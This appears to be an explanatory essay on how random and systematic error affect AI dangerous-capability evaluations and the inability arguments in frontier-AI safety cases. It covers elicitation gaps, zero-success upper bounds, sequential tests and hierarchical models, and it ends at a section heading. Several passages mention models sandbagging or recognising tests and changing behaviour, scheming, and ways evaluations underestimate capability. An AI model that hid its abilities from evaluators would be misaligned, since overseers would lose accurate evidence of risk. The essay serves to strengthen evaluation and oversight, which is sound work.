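# Random and systematic error in AI capability evaluations, and how safety cases state their uncertainty

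## What does a safety case claim about what a model cannot do?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, run many such tests before a release. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to build a biological weapon, or misleading the people who supervise the model. A low score on one of these tests counts as evidence that the model is safe. How strong that evidence is depends on how far the score can be from the model's true ability. Part of the difference is random error, which changes from one test run to the next, and part is systematic error, which comes from faults in the test that affect every run. Measurement science has long dealt with both kinds of error in quantities such as length, mass and voltage, and its terms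 apply imperfectly to AI.

A safety case connects test scores to a claim of safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its scope fixes the system and the conditions of use. Its objectives set the acceptable level of risk; the paper's own sketch for a frontier model sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer must then show, with arguments and evidence, that the system meets the objectives, and the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Industries such as energy and petrochemicals adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. Critics say that a safety case can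 give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners think the method works.

The simplest argument a developer can make is that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. It distinguishes this from control arguments, which say the system could not do the harm given the safeguards around it, and trustworthiness arguments, which say the system could do the harm but reliably will not. Few developers write out an inability argument in full. But anyone who cites capability evaluations to show that a system is safe is implicitly making one, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff helped write the 2024 paper, points out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*.

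*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes between direct and indirect arguments that a model cannot do something dangerous. A direct argument rests on tests of the dangerous act itself, while an indirect one rests on tests of a skill that the act supposedly requires. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an indirect argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims a model's developer did not intend, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human operator and a degree of situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) to cause severe harm this way. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

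*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers after about four person-months of work. They praised the clarity of the argument and the decision to publish it, but challenged its premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls. If the reviewers are right, a perfect measurement of Gemini's stealth would still leave the conclusion unsupported. An inability argument can therefore fail because of errors in the score or because of a flaw in the reasoning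 around it.

Support for inability arguments has since weakened further. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind safety case to rely mainly on control, and finds strong reasons to delete the inability branch altogether. Deleting it would not solve the measurement problem. AISI expects arguments for more capable systems to still include some claim of inability. For instance, a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse must still argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

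### From the top claim down to a score

The template by Goemans and colleagues concerns cyberattacks and a hypothetical model. It is a tree in which each claim rests on narrower claims beneath it, until a claim is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Two kinds of step connect a claim to the ones beneath it. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example total cyber risk into the risks from separate kinds of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, and always adds a side-claim that the replacement is fair. Goemans and colleagues also attach defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence.

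At the top stands the claim that the model, once deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The word "unacceptable" stays qualitative here, because Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably. The claim then splits into conventional attacks, whose techniques are familiar, and novel ones, which a developer cannot test for in advance and has to watch for after release. Conventional attacks split again into risk models. A risk model names a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. The worked example is a "Technical Non-Expert", say a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot lift this person to the level of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.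 Only the easiest risk models need testing, on the reasoning that a model which cannot help with simple attacks will hardly help with difficult ones. (This presumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models, which is not always so.)

Evaluators can't test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so the next step goes from the risk model to proxy tasks, which are testable tasks that stand in for the harmful activity. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Failure on the exercises then represents inability to attack real infrastructure. The side-claim is that the exercises predict real proficiency and that the pass mark falls where a real attacker would begin to benefit. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how unaided people of each tier would score, but volunteers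 in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. In the reworked DeepMind case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists noisy human baselines as an open weakness and notes that the comparison between model and human reverses on two of the five tasks.

The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. The model may work through the exercises alone, with hints from an evaluator, or as an assistant to human volunteers in a controlled trial. A skilled attacker might do better by building an automated agent around the model than by typing questions into a chat window. Results from one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in the others, and the developer has to defend the selection.

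The lowest level of the argument replaces the claim "the model cannot do these tasks in this setting" with "the model scored below the Apprentice baseline in this setting". This is the second time the argument substitutes a score for a capability, and the most direct, since the link between the two claims depends only on the quality of the test. The side-claim is that the evaluators made no material mistakes and elicited as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues name two ways this can fail: prosaic underelicitation, in which the evaluators do not try hard enough, and sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. Their template assumes, without evidence, that these two cover every important cause. In 2024 they also thought sandbagging very unlikely in current models. By 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier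 AI Safety Decisions* listed the possibility that a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour among the open weaknesses of high importance for the inability branch.

### Error that averages out and error that stays

Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Evaluators may try different prompts, give the model tools and a scaffold (software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps), let it use more computation, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). According to Goemans and colleagues, such measures can improve performance dramatically. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability an evaluation measured and the capability that the people or conditions of concern could bring out.

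Suppose an evaluator sets a model 50 capture-the-flag exercises. With working software the model would solve 25 of them on average. But the scaffold has a bug: it cuts off long task descriptions, and so the model always fails ten exercises that it could otherwise solve. Models also produce their answers partly at random, so the count moves about from run to run. The first run gives 13. A second gives 16, and over hundreds of runs the average settles at 15. For any one run,

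measured score = true value + systematic error + random error

and for the first run this is 13 = 25 − 10 − 2. The 2 is random error, which varies between repetitions and averages out as they accumulate. The 10 is systematic error, which stays the same on every repetition, and a thousand further runs would only fix the wrong number more precisely. An elicitation gap is a systematic error of this sort, and its sign is the worrying one, because it makes a model look less capable than it is. Other systematic errors push the score up, for example when a model has seen the solutions in training.

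The standard reference on error and uncertainty is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It is usually called the GUM, after its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. The GUM distinguishes error, which is the difference between a result and the value sought and can't be known exactly, from uncertainty, which describes the spread of values one could reasonably believe given the evidence. An evaluator who finds the truncation bug can correct the score for it, or fix it and rerun the test, and is then left with some uncertainty about the correction. Until then, the evaluator sees a steady 15 out of 50 and can't detect the bug from the scores alone.

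### The true value of what?

In the example, the true value was 25 out of 50, the average number of exercises the model would solve with one attempt at each and that scaffold working properly. Someone defending a power grid might want a different number. In metrology, the measurand is the quantity a measurement is meant to determine, and "what the model can do" could refer to at least four measurands.

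One is average success per attempt. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define a model's capability on a question as the share of its answers that would be correct if one sampled them indefinitely. A single answer is a poor guide to this share. In their tests on real models, questions that a model got wrong in one sample had long-run success rates anywhere between 0 and 1.

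An attacker, however, can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, that chance is about 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100. The second candidate is therefore success within a budget of attempts or of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Under this definition, a lucky run is part of what is being measured rather than noise, because the attacker needs only one success. How much the extra attempts help depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. It is obvious when a flag has been captured, but an attacker may not be able to tell that a recipe for a toxin is faulty.

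A model's average success rate per attempt is not enough to calculate how many tasks it will solve when given several attempts at each. A model that averages 5% over 100 tasks may have a 5% chance on each task, in which case it will solve about 64 of them if given 20 attempts at each. Or it may solve five tasks every time and the other 95 never, in which case 20 attempts will still solve only five. If a safety case reports only the average, a reader cannot tell which kind of model it describes. Yang and colleagues measured a related problem on 500 mathematics questions. They used whether one sampled answer was correct to predict whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, would solve the question within k attempts. The root-mean-square error, worked out from their figures, was about 23 percentage points for one attempt and 39 for 64 attempts.

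A third candidate, which the cyber template uses, is what a specified actor could reach with specified effort. Goemans and colleagues define prosaic underelicitation relative to the threat actor, so it occurs when the actor could foreseeably get more out of the model than the evaluators did. A week of careful prompting by evaluators might be enough if the actor is the data analyst with $1,000. It would be far too little for the strongest actor on their list, a state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation, takes years over it, and may fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that no evaluator has seen. The same test result can therefore be adequate evidence in one risk model and inadequate in another.

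The last candidate is what any future method could reach. It matters most for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because the developer cannot withdraw the model when someone finds a better scaffold. It is also the candidate that nobody can measure. Buhl and colleagues narrow it with a time limit. Their sketch of a safety case adds one buffer for a year of expected progress in scaffolding and prompting, and another for further training using a tenth of the original computation. The case lapses once progress has used up either buffer.

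The GUM treats the choice among these as a source of uncertainty. JCGM writes that the first step in any measurement is to specify the measurand, and since a complete description would take an infinite amount of information, every specification leaves something open. Its example is the thickness of a sheet of material. Someone measures it with a micrometer, corrects for temperature and for the pressure of the instrument, and gets an excellent result. At another spot on the sheet the result would have been different and just as correct, because nobody had specified where to measure. The spread between spots sets a minimum uncertainty that only a fuller definition can lower, however good the micrometer. The guide also warns that loose definitions lead laboratories to disagree about what is supposedly the same quantity.

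Like the thickness of the metal sheet, a claim that a model "cannot find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" has more than one correct measurement. For the model in the example above, 5% and 64% are both correct. The evaluator is in a worse position than the metrologist, who can measure the sheet in ten places and calculate the spread. An evaluator can vary the number of attempts and the scaffold, but cannot sample methods that have not been invented yet.

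The more accurate a measurement has to be, the more complete the definition of what is being measured must be. JCGM notes that measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest millimetre doesn't require stating a temperature, but measuring it to the nearest micrometre does, because warming the bar by one degree lengthens it by about ten micrometres. In AI, how complete the definition must be depends on how close the model is to the danger threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. When a model fails even the easiest exercises under every setting, all four definitions give the same verdict. When it comes close to the threshold, they give different verdicts. AISI says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, partly because doubt grows about whether the evaluations represent the truly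 risky capabilities.

Published cases do not always meet even the looser standard. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* could not establish whether the system under assurance was the language model alone or the model together with its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. It also found it unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees, and it had to supply its own definition of severe harm. In the GUM's terms, the case did not fully describe its measurand, and a reader cannot put an upper limit on the resulting uncertainty.

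### An estimate or an upper bound

Two organisations that work on elicitation have chosen different targets. METR evaluates frontier models, and Goemans and colleagues cite its guidelines as an outside standard for elicitation. METR targets the full capability that is likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of enhancement after training. It gives three practical reasons: people may fine-tune a released or stolen model, many users will try many approaches, and a developer could otherwise tune a model to fail just the tasks in the test.

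METR asks the evaluator to do only part of that enhancement. The evaluator does a moderate amount of work on a set of practice tasks, then runs the real test and sorts the failures. Some are spurious, such as when the model refuses on ethical grounds, the scaffold truncates the instructions, or the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. A little training or a bug fix would remove these on any task, so the evaluator either fixes them and repeats the run or counts the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. These count as failures if genuine attempts to fix them on the practice tasks have not worked. A third group involves trade-offs, where a fix for one task would harm performance on another. For example, a habit of checking every step might save one run but use up the budget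 in the next. The evaluator may fix these too, or make a reasonable attempt on the practice tasks and count the failures that remain. The final score is therefore what metrologists call a corrected result, the raw score plus an allowance for recognised systematic effects. METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and that its recommendations were reasoned guesses.

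Clymer defines a capability evaluation differently in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, which studies how to use possibly untrustworthy models safely. In his definition, an evaluation produces an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden points of entry) that a model inserts into company code in a month. The evaluator constructs a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from that performance to a bound on the original measure.

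Suppose the highest score anyone could get from a model with plausible effort is 40%. By METR's standard, which concerns estimates, 38% is a good result and 60% is a poor one. By Clymer's, which concerns upper bounds, 60% is valid but loose, and 38% fails because it is too low. A bound is the more natural target for an inability argument, since the developer wants to claim that the model can do "at most this much", but it is much harder to defend. An evaluator can support an estimate by showing that scores stopped rising despite thorough effort, but to support a bound, the evaluator has to give a reason why nobody in the deployment will do better.

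Clymer's reason depends on who might do better, so he separates two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation limits what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. The developer appoints a red team to play the attacker and argues that it is at least as capable as the real attackers. In his example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined and are probably more skilled. The comparison is of labour and skill, so it is at least clear how to make it, but it holds only if the deployment stays fixed. He writes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community, so for models that the public can keep improving, the developer must either forecast progress or repeat the evaluation at intervals.

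Generalisation-bounding elicitation aims to put an upper bound on how dangerously the model could behave if some input in deployment unlocked behaviour it never showed in testing. A red team cannot settle this by working harder than real attackers would, because the model's own behaviour may be the obstacle. The model may be sandbagging, may have learned an aversion to harmful tasks, or may be imitating how a person would work when a less human approach would be more effective. On this last point, Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. The developer therefore has to build a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might, for instance by fine-tuning it on the capability in question, and then argue that the fine-tuning worked. Clymer regards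 the effectiveness of elicitation as ultimately a messy empirical question.

A safety case's risk model determines which kind of bound it needs. The cyber template is about misuse by people, so Goemans and colleagues treat sandbagging as the lesser concern. DeepMind's case is about what Gemini might do of its own accord, so a bound on human adversaries would be of little use there.

### Scores and a theory of capability

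Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, dispute an assumption that all four candidates so far share, that a score free of error is a capability. They argue that a benchmark result is an inference, and that whoever draws it relies on some theory of what it means to be capable, usually without stating which. They borrow alternative theories from psychometrics, the science of testing people.

Nearly all AI evaluations use classical test theory, in which observed score = true score + random error, and the random error averages zero. In practice, evaluators count the right answers and treat every question as equally informative. In item response theory, a model has a hidden ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a weight a. The probability of a right answer is σ(aθ − b), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weight reflects how sharply a question separates able models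 from less able ones, and two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates if they miss questions of different weight. In a third theory, cognitive diagnosis, capability is a list of separate skills, and a question may require several of them.

Jo and Wilson think that these theories need changes before they fit AI. The theories assume that mistakes are random, which is roughly true of people. Language models, however, change their answers systematically with the phrasing of a question, with settings such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), and with whatever text came before. Jo and Wilson therefore model the observed score on each question as the true score plus a shift for phrasing, another for settings, another for context, and a random error. This is the equation from the exercise example with the systematic term split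 by cause. But a benchmark normally contains only one phrasing of each question, all written by the same few people, so nobody can use its results to separate the model's ability from its response to that style of writing.

They tried four theories on seven small open models and eight language tasks, each task in many phrasings. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate at detecting sarcasm and at deciding whether any word in a list belongs to a given category, yet its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm, where the questions were easier. The other two theories both describe performance in terms of skills, and their results differed more sharply. One included world knowledge as a skill and attributed many of the failures to a lack of it, so its estimates of the models' social reasoning were markedly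 higher than the other's. Because the models were small and the tasks elementary, the result doesn't show how far the theories would diverge on cyberattacks. Agreement on rankings is also less useful for a safety case than for a leaderboard, since the developer has to compare one model with a fixed threshold and needs an accurate estimate of that model's ability.

Jo and Wilson consider two objections. Some researchers regard benchmarks as engineering tools for quick iteration, for which a simple average is good enough. Others care only whether a score predicts what happens in the world. The second objection is partly persuasive here, because a regulator wants to know about harm and has no particular interest in a model's hidden θ. Jo and Wilson reply that prediction and interpretation should work together, and that unclear inferences inflate confidence. This reply seems right for an inability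 argument, because the harm in question has usually not happened yet. With no record of outcomes to check the score against, an inability argument has to rely on the inference from the score to the capability.

As a remedy, Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed, and whether another theory would change the result. In their own entry on variation, they report that they averaged over phrasings but held the settings constant and did not give the models several attempts and keep the best one. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a developer who did the same in a safety case would report the 5% and leave out the 64%.

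## How much uncertainty comes from limited tasks and attempts?

Suppose the evaluators in the example have fixed the truncation bug and agreed to measure average success per attempt. Their score will still differ from the true value because they use only a sample of the possible tasks and record only a sample of the model's possible attempts. A different set of 50 exercises would have given a different score, and so would another run on the same 50.

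Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard statistics of sampling to language model evaluations, most of which then appeared without any error bars. He supposes that the tasks come at random from a much larger, unseen population, and that the evaluator wants the model's average over that population. With n tasks and k attempts at each,

variance of the average score = task variance / n + attempt variance / (n × k)

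Task variance measures how much the model's success rate differs between tasks. Attempt variance measures how much the outcome changes between attempts at the same task. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and it gives the typical size of the random error in the score.

Extra attempts at the same tasks shrink only the second term, which comes from variation between attempts. In Miller's illustration, success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the task variance is 1/12 and the attempt variance is 1/6. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points with one attempt per task, 5.8 with two, 5.0 with four and 4.5 with ten. Even unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 4.1. One attempt at each of 500 different tasks, the same total as ten at each of 50, would reduce it to 2.2.

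*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same holds for any fixed total number of attempts, n × k. The second term is then constant, so the best plan is always to use as many tasks as possible. But good tasks can be scarce. The validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, has only 26 questions at the hardest level.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to give the opposite advice. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the noise from attempts was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over more attempts helped a lot. The finding is about comparing two models on the same questions, where a hard question lowers both scores and much of the task variance cancels. An inability argument compares one model with a threshold, and nothing cancels. (If the threshold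 is a human score on the same tasks, some of it may, provided that people and models find the same tasks hard.)

Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the sampling temperature until the model gives the same answer every time. In one of his examples, this removes the attempt variance but triples the task variance, because the model now always solves questions it used to solve 60% of the time and always fails those it used to solve 40% of the time. In another example, lowering the temperature changes the average score.

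Evaluators also choose how to word each task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats these wordings as another sample with its own variance, which evaluators can reduce only by trying more wordings. If they use a single style of prompt throughout, its effect on the average score behaves like a systematic error. It is still unsettled how many such sources of error matter, and Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, list identifying and quantifying them among the field's open questions.

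### The tasks in the test and the tasks outside it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the tasks in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential tasks similar to those.

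Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are usually close, but their uncertainties are not. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so the task variance drops out of the formula and enough attempts will reduce the uncertainty to almost nothing. For generalized accuracy both terms remain. In Miller's illustration with 50 tasks and ten attempts at each, the standard error is 1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.5 points for generalized accuracy. An evaluator who reports "± 1.8" without naming the quantity may lead readers to apply it to the wrong one. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the work, warns of a similar confusion in comparisons, where two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

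An inability argument nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because attackers do not choose their targets from the benchmark. Wang allows an exception when only a specific set of questions matters, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. A safety case might come close to this exception if it concerned one known act, such as exploiting a particular flaw in a particular program.

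Generalized accuracy still covers only tasks similar to those in the test. Experts write the capture-the-flag exercises they can think of and score, so the exercises aren't a random sample of all possible attacks. The error bar on generalized accuracy therefore accounts for chance in which exercises of this kind were included, but not for any difference between the exercises and real attacks.

The NIST work is also relevant to choosing which tasks to include. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that the question writers assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The writers may have labelled the questions badly, but the result is still a reason to add some hard tasks to the cyber template, which tests only the easiest risk models.

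### When the model never succeeds

The best result for a developer making an inability argument is no successes, but the usual formula for the standard error fails in that case. For one attempt at each of n tasks, it estimates the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate. When p is zero, the estimate is also zero, even though five failures in a row would not prove that success is impossible.

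It is better to ask which success rates would make the result surprising. A model that succeeds with probability p on each of n independent trials will fail all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robotics, calculates upper bounds on the failure rate of robots that have not yet failed. The bound is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. After 100 trials it is about 3%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

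All these rates are per attempt. To show that an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the evaluators would need about 5,800 trials with no successes.

A clean result, in which no prompt produces harm, cannot rule out sufficiently rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates how far a clean result should shift a reader's belief. On a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, a clean result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, because a clean result is likely at either rate. Kaur finds that even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot change the odds between a rate and half that rate by a factor of two once the higher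 rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur proposes better elicitation rather than more prompts. Suppose a red team could elicit the harm 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. One failed attempt by that team would be as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts in the test for 0.1% against 0.05%. The red team's success rates here are invented for illustration. Measuring the 90% for a real red team would require trying it on models known to have the capability.

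### Repeated attempts at the same task

The bounds above require independent trials, and attempts at the same task are not independent. A model that has failed a task nine times will probably fail it the tenth time. Of the two models above that both average 5%, one has a 5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and the probability that it fails 300 attempts in a row is about one in five million. The other always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. If the evaluators pick 30 tasks at random and make ten attempts at each, the last nine attempts at each task add no information about this second model, and the probability that they see no success is 0.95^30, or 21%.

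Real models fall somewhere in between. The within-task correlation, ρ, is the task variance as a share of task variance plus attempt variance. It is 0 when every task is equally hard for the model and 1 when all attempts at a task end the same way. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the evaluators have the equivalent of about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For 300 attempts on 30 tasks with a correlation of 0.5, this is 300/5.5, or about 55. If none of the attempts succeeds, the upper bound is about 5%, where 300 independent trials would have given about 1%. As the attempts increase, the equivalent number approaches n/ρ, in this case 60, and never passes it. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 throughout.

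| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

This is easy to overlook. Mustahsan and colleagues themselves give a formula that treats every attempt as independent, about a page before the correct one. Tasks can also be related. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test where many questions share one passage, tripled once he allowed for the grouping. Capture-the-flag exercises built around the same vulnerable program would form a similar group.

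The calculation for zero successes has two weaknesses. The formula for equivalent trials comes from the variance of an average, so using it in an upper bound is an approximation. More seriously, evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from a test that the model always fails, because there is no variation to divide between tasks and attempts. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) had this problem in a security study. An event never occurred in 141 trials, and early drafts gave an upper bound of 2.65%. But the trials came from only nine configurations of the system, and the outcome could not vary within a configuration. Counting configurations instead of trials raised the bound to 29.9%.

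The correlation therefore has to be estimated from other data, such as the results of other models that sometimes succeed at the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models 64 times on each question in GAIA's validation set and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the level of difficulty. For 300 failed attempts on 30 tasks, correlations in that range give an upper bound of about 4% to 8%. We can only guess how well these correlations apply to a model that never succeeds.

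### A test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim of inability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluators start by assuming that the model is dangerous, meaning that its success rate is at least some threshold p₀, and try to reject that assumption. They choose p₀ and a tolerable probability, α, of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. They then run n independent trials, count the successes, and calculate the probability of seeing that many successes or fewer if the true rate were exactly p₀. If this probability is at most α, they conclude that the rate is below p₀.

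For a threshold of 1% and an α of 5%, a model passes if it has no successes in 299 trials. The test can instead allow one success in 473 trials or two in 628. The longer versions are useful because they make a harmless model less likely to fail by chance. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of failing the 299-trial version and an 8% chance of failing the 473-trial version.

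Evaluators who plan for 299 trials and see a success at trial 250 cannot keep going until the count looks acceptable, since that would raise the chance of clearing a dangerous model. A sequential test lets them check after every trial. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised and which *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes for checking computer systems by simulation. The evaluators name a dangerous rate, say 1%, and a harmless one, say 0.1%. After each trial they divide the probability of the results so far at the harmless rate by their probability at the dangerous rate. Each failed attempt multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluators clear the model when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and reject it when the ratio drops to β/(1 − α), where α is the tolerable probability of clearing a dangerous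 model and β that of rejecting a harmless one. With an α of 5% and a β of 8%, a model that never succeeds passes after 322 trials, instead of the 473 needed when the number of trials is fixed. Each success means the model needs about 254 more failed attempts to pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for ten independent capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides this 5% error rate (α) by the number of tests. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, each capability would need 528 trials without a success.

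Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The required numbers of trials also rest on favourable assumptions. The trials have to be independent, so 300 attempts on 30 tasks would not count as 300 trials. The scoring has to catch every success. Someone has to choose p₀ in advance, which is difficult when the top claim of the safety case is only that the risk is not "unacceptable". The conclusion also applies only to the success rate under the elicitation the evaluators used.

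### Borrowing strength from related tasks

Few evaluators can afford 299 independent tasks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiBayES* that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. HiBayES is a statistical method and software package from AISI that is designed to extract more information from small samples, including those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

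A hierarchical Bayesian model can group attempts by task, tasks by subdomain, such as web security, and subdomains by domain, such as cyber. It gives each task, subdomain and domain its own adjustment to the odds of success. It assumes that the adjustments at each level come from a common distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. This produces partial pooling, in which the estimate for a subdomain with little data moves towards the average of the other subdomains. It moves further when there are fewer data and when the subdomains are more alike. For example, if an AI model fails all five attempts at web exercises but solves 30% of the exercises in other subdomains, the web results alone suggest a success rate of 0%. A hierarchical model would put the rate somewhere between 0% and 30%, with a wide interval because five attempts provide little evidence.

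The result is a probability distribution for the success rate, which helps with decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold of 25% correct answers and question whether a score of 24.9% is harmless if 25.1% is dangerous. The evaluator can instead use the distribution to state the probability that the true rate exceeds 25%.

Keller and colleagues recommend a related technique, the generalized linear mixed model. In their tests it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates task variance from attempt variance. On two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83%. On the task about reading tables, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more between questions. The task about logical fallacies showed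 the opposite pattern, so more attempts per question would help more there.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates and could make AI models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the score many times on random selections of whole groups, accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted a good deal when data were scarce. On an agentic benchmark, hierarchical statistical models were four times less sensitive to the amount of data when estimating the effect of extra reasoning. The comparison uses the HiBayES package and was intended to promote hierarchical models, so an independent replication would be welcome.

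Pooling helps least when the model fails every attempt, which is the case that matters most for an inability argument. With no successes on any task to draw on, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, the distribution that the evaluator assumes before seeing any data. If 100 independent attempts share a single success rate and all fail, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9% on that rate. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives about 1.9%.

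### A biology trial that found no significant effect

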